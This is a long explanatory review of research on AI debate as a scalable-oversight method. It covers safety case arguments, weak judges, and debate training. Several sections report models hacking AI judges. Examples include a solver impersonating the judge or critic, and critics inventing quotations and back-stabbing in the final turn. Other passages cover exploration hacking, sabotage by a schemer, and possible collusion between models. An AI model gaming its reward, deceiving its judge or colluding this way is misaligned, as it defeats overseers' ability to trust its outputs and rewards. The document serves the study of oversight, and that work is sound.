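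These theorems are about verdicts, but a correct verdict doesn't control what else a debate's transcript conveys to the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, examined what else developers would need in order to rely on debate. Its *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, considers an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions. Another works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. They would have to defend four claims:

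1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When debaters play that well, the AI gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small once the AI is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have converged even though better strategies existed. UK AISI had several ideas for detecting this, such as training a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, but no reliable method.

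A theorem about debate mainly supports part of the second claim. It can show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination in which human judges check every branch. Developers would still have to argue that the full examination finds the truth. The examination might miss truths that people know only from experience with many examples. A liar might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, which cross-examination can expose but prover-estimator debate can't. The human verdicts must also be free of serious shared biases.

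To support the third claim, UK AISI would keep training the AI while it is in use, through debates about its answers and actions, with the same rewards as before. This can correct new bad behavior only after some of it has happened, so the fourth claim requires low stakes. If the AI takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% of them are bad, about ten bad actions will get through, so the argument works only if serious sabotage would take many more than ten. UK AISI assumes these errors are as harmful as if a skilled schemer had chosen them. It would also hold several debates about each research paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them.

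The third and fourth claims both fail where a single bad action could be disastrous. UK AISI concluded that, with 2025 techniques, the argument was not strong even for low stakes. Most experiments until then had used questions about stories and simple debates with few levels, so they provided little evidence on whether training reaches the equilibrium or whether real arguments are stable enough.

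## Weaker AI models as judges, 2024 to 2026

In the story debates, the judge lacked only the text. People who supervise very capable AI may have all the material and still be unable to follow it. To imitate this, researchers have run debates in which the judge sees all the material but is a weaker AI model than the debaters. The judge stands in for a person, and the debaters for AI that is better than people at the task.

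In one question of this kind, Joy can read 8 pages of a book in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The judge sees the whole problem and two short programs, one of which correctly calculates the answer of five hours. The debaters' only possible advantage over the judge is being better at math or at finding bugs.

### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 two-answer questions from each. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the story debates. In five others, which covered subjects such as grade-school math, logic and common misconceptions, the judge could see everything the debaters could. The last set combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

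Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. They argued for three rounds, and in every round each debater drafted four arguments and used the one that seemed most persuasive. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. When there was a hidden article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help, although every judge did best by reading the article itself. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, debate did much less for them:

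| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result is only weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. The more relevant evidence comes from the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which gained a little or nothing from debate.

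One-round debates worked about as well as three-round debates, and letting debaters choose the best of four drafts made no clear difference. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no significant effect or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges, when told to do this, relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the debate.

Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small when nothing was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues had found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues saw this growth only on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article being debated. This weakens the case that debate will improve automatically as models do, because the trend may depend on debaters having something to quote.

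### Why answering alone is the stricter comparison

Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser defends a wrong answer half of the time, so debate may look good merely because it harms the judge's accuracy less. If judges are no more accurate with debate than when they answer alone, without the stronger model's help, they aren't benefiting from that model's extra ability.

Comparing debate with the judge alone is a strict test only when the judge can see everything, since almost any information helps a judge who hasn't read the story. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a significant lead over the judge alone would be strong evidence for debate, and that they hadn't found one. They remained optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates, so some training in judging might change the result.

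They also had the stronger model defend the answer it believed. On the text questions with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time. As a lone adviser, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge noticed its mistakes much more often but also rejected more of its correct answers.

This trade might be worthwhile even if overall accuracy doesn't improve. As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones with an adviser, but 88% and 50% with debate. If the model is right 84% of the time, the judge reaches the correct verdict about 83% of the time with the adviser and 82% with debate. But wrong answers that the judge accepts fall from 13% of all answers to 8%. If the verdicts serve as rewards, fewer of the model's wrong answers get rewarded.

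### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge's accuracy can also be high for reasons unrelated to supervision. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a judge that accepts whatever answer a strong model picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of grade-school math problems, so this judge would be right just as often. But it would also accept the model's answer if the model lied.

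Their benchmark therefore compares how much an AI gains by arguing for the true answer with how much it gains by arguing for the false one. They run each question both ways and calculate the agent score difference,

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false).

The judge assigns probability p_true to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false to the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. The score is the difference between their natural logarithms, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero, because the AI is equally convincing whether it is honest or lying. In a debate between two copies of a model that write at the same time, switching which copy counts as the honest one leaves the transcript unchanged, so the score contains the same information as a measure of the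 judge's accuracy.

In a small test, GPT-4o-mini judged arguments about 100 grade-school math problems. The debaters were stronger models, and some had a calculator that the judge lacked. The scores come from a related formula and range from −2 to 2, where zero again means that honesty has no advantage.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate, in four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
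| Judge reads one argument and asks no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored about a full point higher than consultancy, but less than 0.2 points higher than the judge alone. The highest debate score amounts to an average probability of about 86% for the right answer, compared with 81% for the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and the only difference was that in consultancy the judge could ask the adviser questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that these conversations made the judge easier to manipulate.

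Two turns of debate worked about as well as four. That may be because the problems were easy, since in the 2018 theory longer debates help only on harder ones. The scores are averages, so a rare lie that succeeds completely might not show up in them. They also reflect real deception only if a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves much like one that wants to deceive.

### Debaters who choose their own answers

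In most debate experiments, one debater has to defend an answer they know is wrong. Elasky and Nakasako argued that developers shouldn't train models to do this. In a study from February 2026, they had models debate their own solutions to programming problems and to ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve working out a rule from a few colored grids and applying it to a new grid. Each debater could be right or wrong, and the judge could approve both solutions or neither.

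GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in 4 and better in 1. In nearly every condition, the judges did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any arguments.

The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. On the programming problems, GPT-5-nano's verdicts on such pairs were right 62% of the time when each model had defended its solution separately, but only 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that at least one must be right. This assumption is safe in the usual experiments, where one side is always right, but in real use a model may end up debating two wrong answers.

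Debate won only one comparison, an encouraging result on the grid puzzles that depended on choosing the best of four speeches. When a GPT-5-mini critic challenged a single solution, this selection raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%, but in consultancy it lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%.

### A critic who may agree

Three months later, the same two researchers and a third got better results with stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to label answers for training. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, writes whether it agrees and why, and the two then exchange arguments. The judge labels the solution right or wrong, and that label could be used as a reward. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no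 critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each label, F1 combines two shares: how many of the judge's uses of the label were correct, and how many of the solutions that deserved it got it. With these shares written as P and R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average for the labels "right" and "wrong." If 61% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

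The original study covered grid puzzles and programming contests. In June the team added math problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which gives these macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer's defense | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
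| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Compared with the proposer's defense, debate clearly helped in five of the eight pairings. But the "Solution only" column is again the stricter comparison, and against it the gain for gpt-oss on math disappears. In that case, the proposer's defense had misled the judge, and debate only undid that effect. About two thirds of the apparent gain for the larger Qwen pair on math has the same cause. The gains on grid puzzles, and for the larger Qwen pair on programming, are large in both comparisons.

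In the original study, the three pairings that improved mainly approved fewer wrong solutions. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly the same. This is a better result than Kenton and colleagues found, because their judges also rejected more right answers. One likely reason is that the opponent in their study always had to disagree, whereas the critic in this one could endorse a correct solution.

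The arguments after the critic's opening added no measurable benefit. In the pairings that showed a benefit, judges reached the same verdict with and without those arguments 94% to 99% of the time. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit, since on the programming problems a second model defending its own solution did not help as much.

The size of some of debate's gains depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt for the programming problems included instructions for the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example itself. Without these instructions, the 35B Qwen judge scored higher when only the proposer argued, and debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7.

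A commenter on the June post also worried that macro-F1 would favor debate, because the metric gives a higher score to a judge that uses both labels more evenly, even if it labels at random. The team responded with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed debate beating consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five pairings that gained. The benefit is therefore real, but on some tasks it is smaller than it appears under macro-F1.

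### When the judge can use the critic

Debate doesn't always help a judge, even when the debater is much better at solving the problems. In the two larger pairs on the programming problems, the debaters led their judges by almost the same margin, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the problems and its judge 65%. For gpt-oss, the figures were 68% and 59%.

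The pairs differed in how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger Qwen critic was much better at this than its judge was when the judge saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, so it had nothing useful to add. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic and judge were about equal.

Elasky and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the 35B Qwen judge with a model as large as the debaters. The larger judge scored 0.81 with only the proposer's defense, up from 0.69 for the smaller one, but the score after debate barely changed. Debate's advantage over the defense alone shrank from 14 points to 3, because the stronger judge could find most of the critic's points on its own.

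The judge also has to check what the critic says. The team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the pairings that gained from a critic, it usually had, with or without one. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Both problems occurred in the same pairings, so the study can't show how much each contributed, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

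This helps explain why the results have varied so much. A judge can be too weak to use a debate, like Gemma 7B in 2024 or Qwen3-4B in both of the 2026 studies, or too strong to need one, like Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself. Debate helps judges between these extremes, and where that range lies depends on the task. The grid puzzles, for example, are hard to solve but fairly easy to check. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of them on its own, compared with 62.5% for its debater, but it could still check whether a proposed rule fit the example grids. With a multiple-choice question about an obscure fact, a judge may have nothing to check.

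The rules of the debate also matter. A critic's opinion is more informative when the critic is allowed to agree, because one that must object will object to everything. Two debaters defending different wrong solutions can make a weak judge more confident. Other recent results are also mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped some AI judges but not others (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) used debate to look for subtle sabotage in research code and found little or no benefit over a lone judge (*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*).

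Debate therefore seems to help when the critic knows something the judge doesn't know but can use. Developers can test for this in advance on problems with known answers, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. On problems nobody can check, they would have to assume that the critic is still better than the judge and that the judge can still follow the critic's arguments.

Developers would also have to trust the critic. In the pairings that gained in the original study, the judge's score after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so developers could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic alone. According to the June post, much of the judge's behavior was probably rubber-stamping. On some of the tasks, the 35B Qwen judge's recall (the share of positive cases it caught) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

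The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said that the debates weren't really adversarial, and that the important test of an oversight method is whether it works when the AI is trying to win. The team agreed that its debates weren't adversarial and planned to train models under both kinds of rules. None of its critics had an incentive to approve a bad solution, so the experiments don't show whether a judge that relies this heavily on its critic would detect a critic that did.

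## Training models by debate, 2023 to 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that had not been trained to win, so the critics had no incentive to mislead the judge. Tests like this show only how a judge responds to the arguments an untrained model happens to make. But Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, and a model rewarded for winning may learn either to be right more often or to exploit the judge's weaknesses (judge hacking).

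### How a model learns to fool a judge

Even very small models can learn to hack a judge, winning its approval with wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math problems, using another model's approval of each solution as the reward. The judge wasn't given the right answers, and there was no critic. One judge approved 57% of the smaller model's answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, approval rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

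In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The solver correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge nearly five times the solver's size accepted the answer.

Wang asked whether hacking depends on how much stronger the solver is than the judge or on how good the judge is. Almost all of these judges were at least as large as the solver, and training still made them accept more wrong answers, so even a judge stronger than the model it supervises can evidently be hacked. Hacking tended to do less damage when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't rule out that the gap between solver and judge matters too.

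### Debaters trained on stories

Early training experiments used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained Claude 2 to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The argument the judge preferred received a reward, and the other received an equal penalty. The judge learned from the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over the same debaters at each stage, so the gain came from improvement in the judge. More skilled debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

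*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate. The model wrote two versions of each speech and was trained toward the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had been trained on human verdicts and stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained one won 67%. When two copies of the trained model debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with copies of the starting model.

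Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone adviser, which argued to the judge without an opponent. Training made the adviser more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the adviser seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. This correlation was much weaker for advisers, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge. An unsupported claim probably looks worse next to an opponent's well-supported one, so training against an opponent gives a model less reason to rely on such claims.

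### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Because these experiments assigned each debater an answer, training could improve the arguments but not the answers. More recent work lets a model propose its own solution and measures whether debate makes the solutions better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, reported the most encouraging results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

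The problems were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school contest. The solver, Alice, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the critic, Bob, was the same model with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It could solve 67% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each debate went as follows:

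1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in her favor. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training without Bob, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. In a third version, a program checked her answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's verdicts could achieve. The other two versions used the correct answers only to measure progress.

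Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that developers would keep only Alice's solutions after training. Bob's job is to make the reward more accurate. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would even accept Bob lying, as long as Alice's solutions end up correct and well-intentioned.

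### Measuring judge hacking

Because a judge that approves everything can still look accurate, Kenton and colleagues measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The invented example below has 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

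| Judge | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Hacked by Alice | 69 | 27 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by Bob | 7 | 1 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.11 |

The MCC falls whether the judge becomes too trusting or too suspicious. In training without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert text impersonating the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

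In debate training, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and these tricks did not appear, but Alice still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

### How much the critic helped

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at these levels:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob therefore closed this share of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the correct answers:

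(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

The absolute gain is about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems. The percentage is sensitive to the upper limit, which comes from a single training run. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

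They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, accuracy rose and then fell. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but wouldn't need an AI judge. Developers without an answer key would see only the reward, which keeps rising as the solutions get worse.

Debate training was slower. The team cut the size of each learning step to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of the training examples improved Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore come from slower learning rather than from Bob's critiques.

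Other ways of helping the judge worked less well than using the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice hacked the judge faster. When she had to write her solution as short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format distracted her from the math.

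### Weaker judges and bad instructions

To test whether debate can make up for a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge very quickly without a critic. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal by Alice after the critique helped more. With both, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. In early tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

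This supports the idea that longer debates matter more when the judge is less capable. But the transcripts are disappointing. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice wrote her rebuttals in capital letters and filled them with accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal.

The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to get the answer wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual, with or without Bob. The judge again remained more reliable with Bob. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. The rewards overrode this instruction too, and by the end he rarely conceded anything, just like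 a Bob told to attack.

As Kenton and colleagues say, following a bad instruction is a mild form of misalignment, because the model stops doing so as soon as another behavior brings more reward. Two models that already shared a hidden goal could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to prevent this habit from forming by starting debate training before a model would collude.

### Critics who learned to bluff

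The length of the critiques had to be limited. Without limits, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic on competition math questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. But in the version with two rounds of argument, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

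The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance calling it incomplete and insufficient as a proof. In the two-round version, it first said the solution appeared correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, was swayed more slowly and to a lesser extent.

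The solver could keep improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, because the training method compares solutions with each other. For each question, it takes eight solutions by the same model and reinforces those that earn more reward than the average. If the judge approves 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, right solutions still earn more on average, so the solver learns to produce them. But if the critic won every time, all eight solutions would earn nothing and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

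Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, earns nothing for being honest, and has the last word. Kenton told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that something as inconsequential as who speaks last can influence AI judges. The remedies Wells and colleagues suggest include heavily penalizing the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would together make the rules robust or whether each would just lead to a subtler trick.

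Their results are preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

### Does the critic need training?

If critics learn to bluff, developers might prefer to leave them untrained. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. They imitated training by generating many texts and selecting the most successful. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair.

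To apply more pressure, one draws n of the 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The solution ranked r from the bottom is then the one kept with probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The same method with the ranking reversed selects the critiques that hurt the solver most, so researchers can strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

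On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or computer-checked proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver extra time to think was more useful.

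Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic at all, so they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic works for a while, until the solver learns to exploit it. Gould and colleagues also suggest that a trained critic may help only once the solver has learned to beat the untrained one. Their method chooses among texts that the model already writes and treats each question separately, so it could not have turned an occasional trick into a habit that works on every problem, as happened when Alice learned to impersonate the judge. With 28 questions in the main analysis, they also could not exclude a small benefit from stronger critiques.

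### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute their better results partly to a harder task and stronger models. The Qwen model could already solve most of its questions, and the stronger judge could already grade them almost perfectly. Wells and colleagues limited each text to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened the model so that it had something left to learn. In the DeepMind experiment, there was plenty of room to improve at both solving and criticizing.

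This is a reasonable explanation for why one experiment gave clearer results, but it doesn't explain why only one set of critics became uncontrolled. The word limits probably matter more. A text of 768 tokens has well over 500 words, several times DeepMind's maximum of 150, and DeepMind's critics hacked the judge when they had no word limit. DeepMind's judge was probably also harder to fool than an older model with 8 billion parameters. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

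The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. In both, the solver learned more with a critic than without one, and the critic learned to exaggerate. DeepMind's Bob still used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but the word limit kept these tactics from winning too often.

With such a limit, a judge could miss the errors that most need an expert's explanation, because explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. The limit also depends on the weaknesses of one judge, and a more skilled critic might mislead that judge in only 50 words.

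In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob on fixed solutions. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He could often tell whether a solution was right, but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change for him to learn from.

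The task made this harder because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem alone to reach a verdict. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, the debate continues until a single small dispute decides it.

### Whether training settles down

Irving and colleagues feared that training might go in circles. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first. After about 40% of the training, the results became fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. This doesn't show that either player had found its best strategy, and Bob's success with the correct answers suggests that ordinary debate training didn't bring out all of Bob's abilities.

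The newer debate rules, which come with proofs that an equilibrium favors honesty, have done badly in training so far. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, in which one model estimates how likely the other's subclaims are to be true, on questions about stories. The players settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of learning to be truthful. The paper concludes that training may not find an equilibrium that favors honesty even when one exists, a possibility the proofs had left open.

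But this experiment was a weak test of the rules. The players started from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The estimator also learned from a much stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, whereas in the theory it loses whatever the prover gains.

### Questions without an answer key

Debate training doesn't need an answer key, so developers could already use it to train models to write essays, plan research or make code more readable, but nobody has shown that it would improve the results. In mathematics, a critic can often point to a false line for a judge to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument.

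Kenton and colleagues also found that when Alice trained on the correct answers, she did much better on the training problems than on new ones. When she trained on a judge's verdicts, her reward on new problems stayed close to her reward in training. They think this is because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A model that learns a trick on a few hackable questions might therefore use it on many others, including ones where nobody can measure the damage.

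Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try debate on less clear-cut tasks, perhaps training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge in place of the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that work only on weak judges, but not those that also work on the stronger judge. The method couldn't be used once the model in training is the most capable one available.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a way to train a critic to point out real errors in longer texts. One model writes a short biography, and the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong. A separate program then compares this claim with Wikipedia, and the critic earns a reward only if the claim is wrong. After training, 88.9% of the claims in the longer biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim and needed 5.7 times as many checks. This is close to the original idea of narrowing a debate to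 one small claim. But it works because the claim can be checked against Wikipedia, whereas a person might have to decide whether a critic's objection to a research plan is sound.

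## Human judges with opinions of their own, 2025 and 2026

A person judging a critic's objection often already has an opinion about the subject, which may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues had shown that a model in training learns to fool an AI judge. Rewarding a model for convincing people would create the same incentive to exploit their weaknesses, and the most useful ones would be mistakes that most people make.

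A majority vote can correct judges' independent mistakes, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when most judges share a misconception. If each of 101 judges has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A debater who knows which questions people tend to get wrong can steer one debate after another toward them.

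### Errors in unknown places

Most proofs about debate assume that human verdicts are right or that their errors are random. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for rules that would still work if people were reliably wrong about a small share, ε, of questions and nobody knew which ones.

As before, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, but Bob may now overrule the human judge. He picks a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he replaces the judge's verdict with any answer he likes. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds even if the judge's errors fall in the worst possible places.

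For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten verdicts. If Alice's argument depends on a single experiment, Bob overrules that verdict and wins. If it depends on a majority of 51 independent observations, and people would say that 41 of them support her, Bob can only reduce her support to 31, and she still wins. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim can withstand this many errors.

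Bob can't list every question he would overrule. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up, much as in cross-examination. The judge can also ask the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving had no solution to that.

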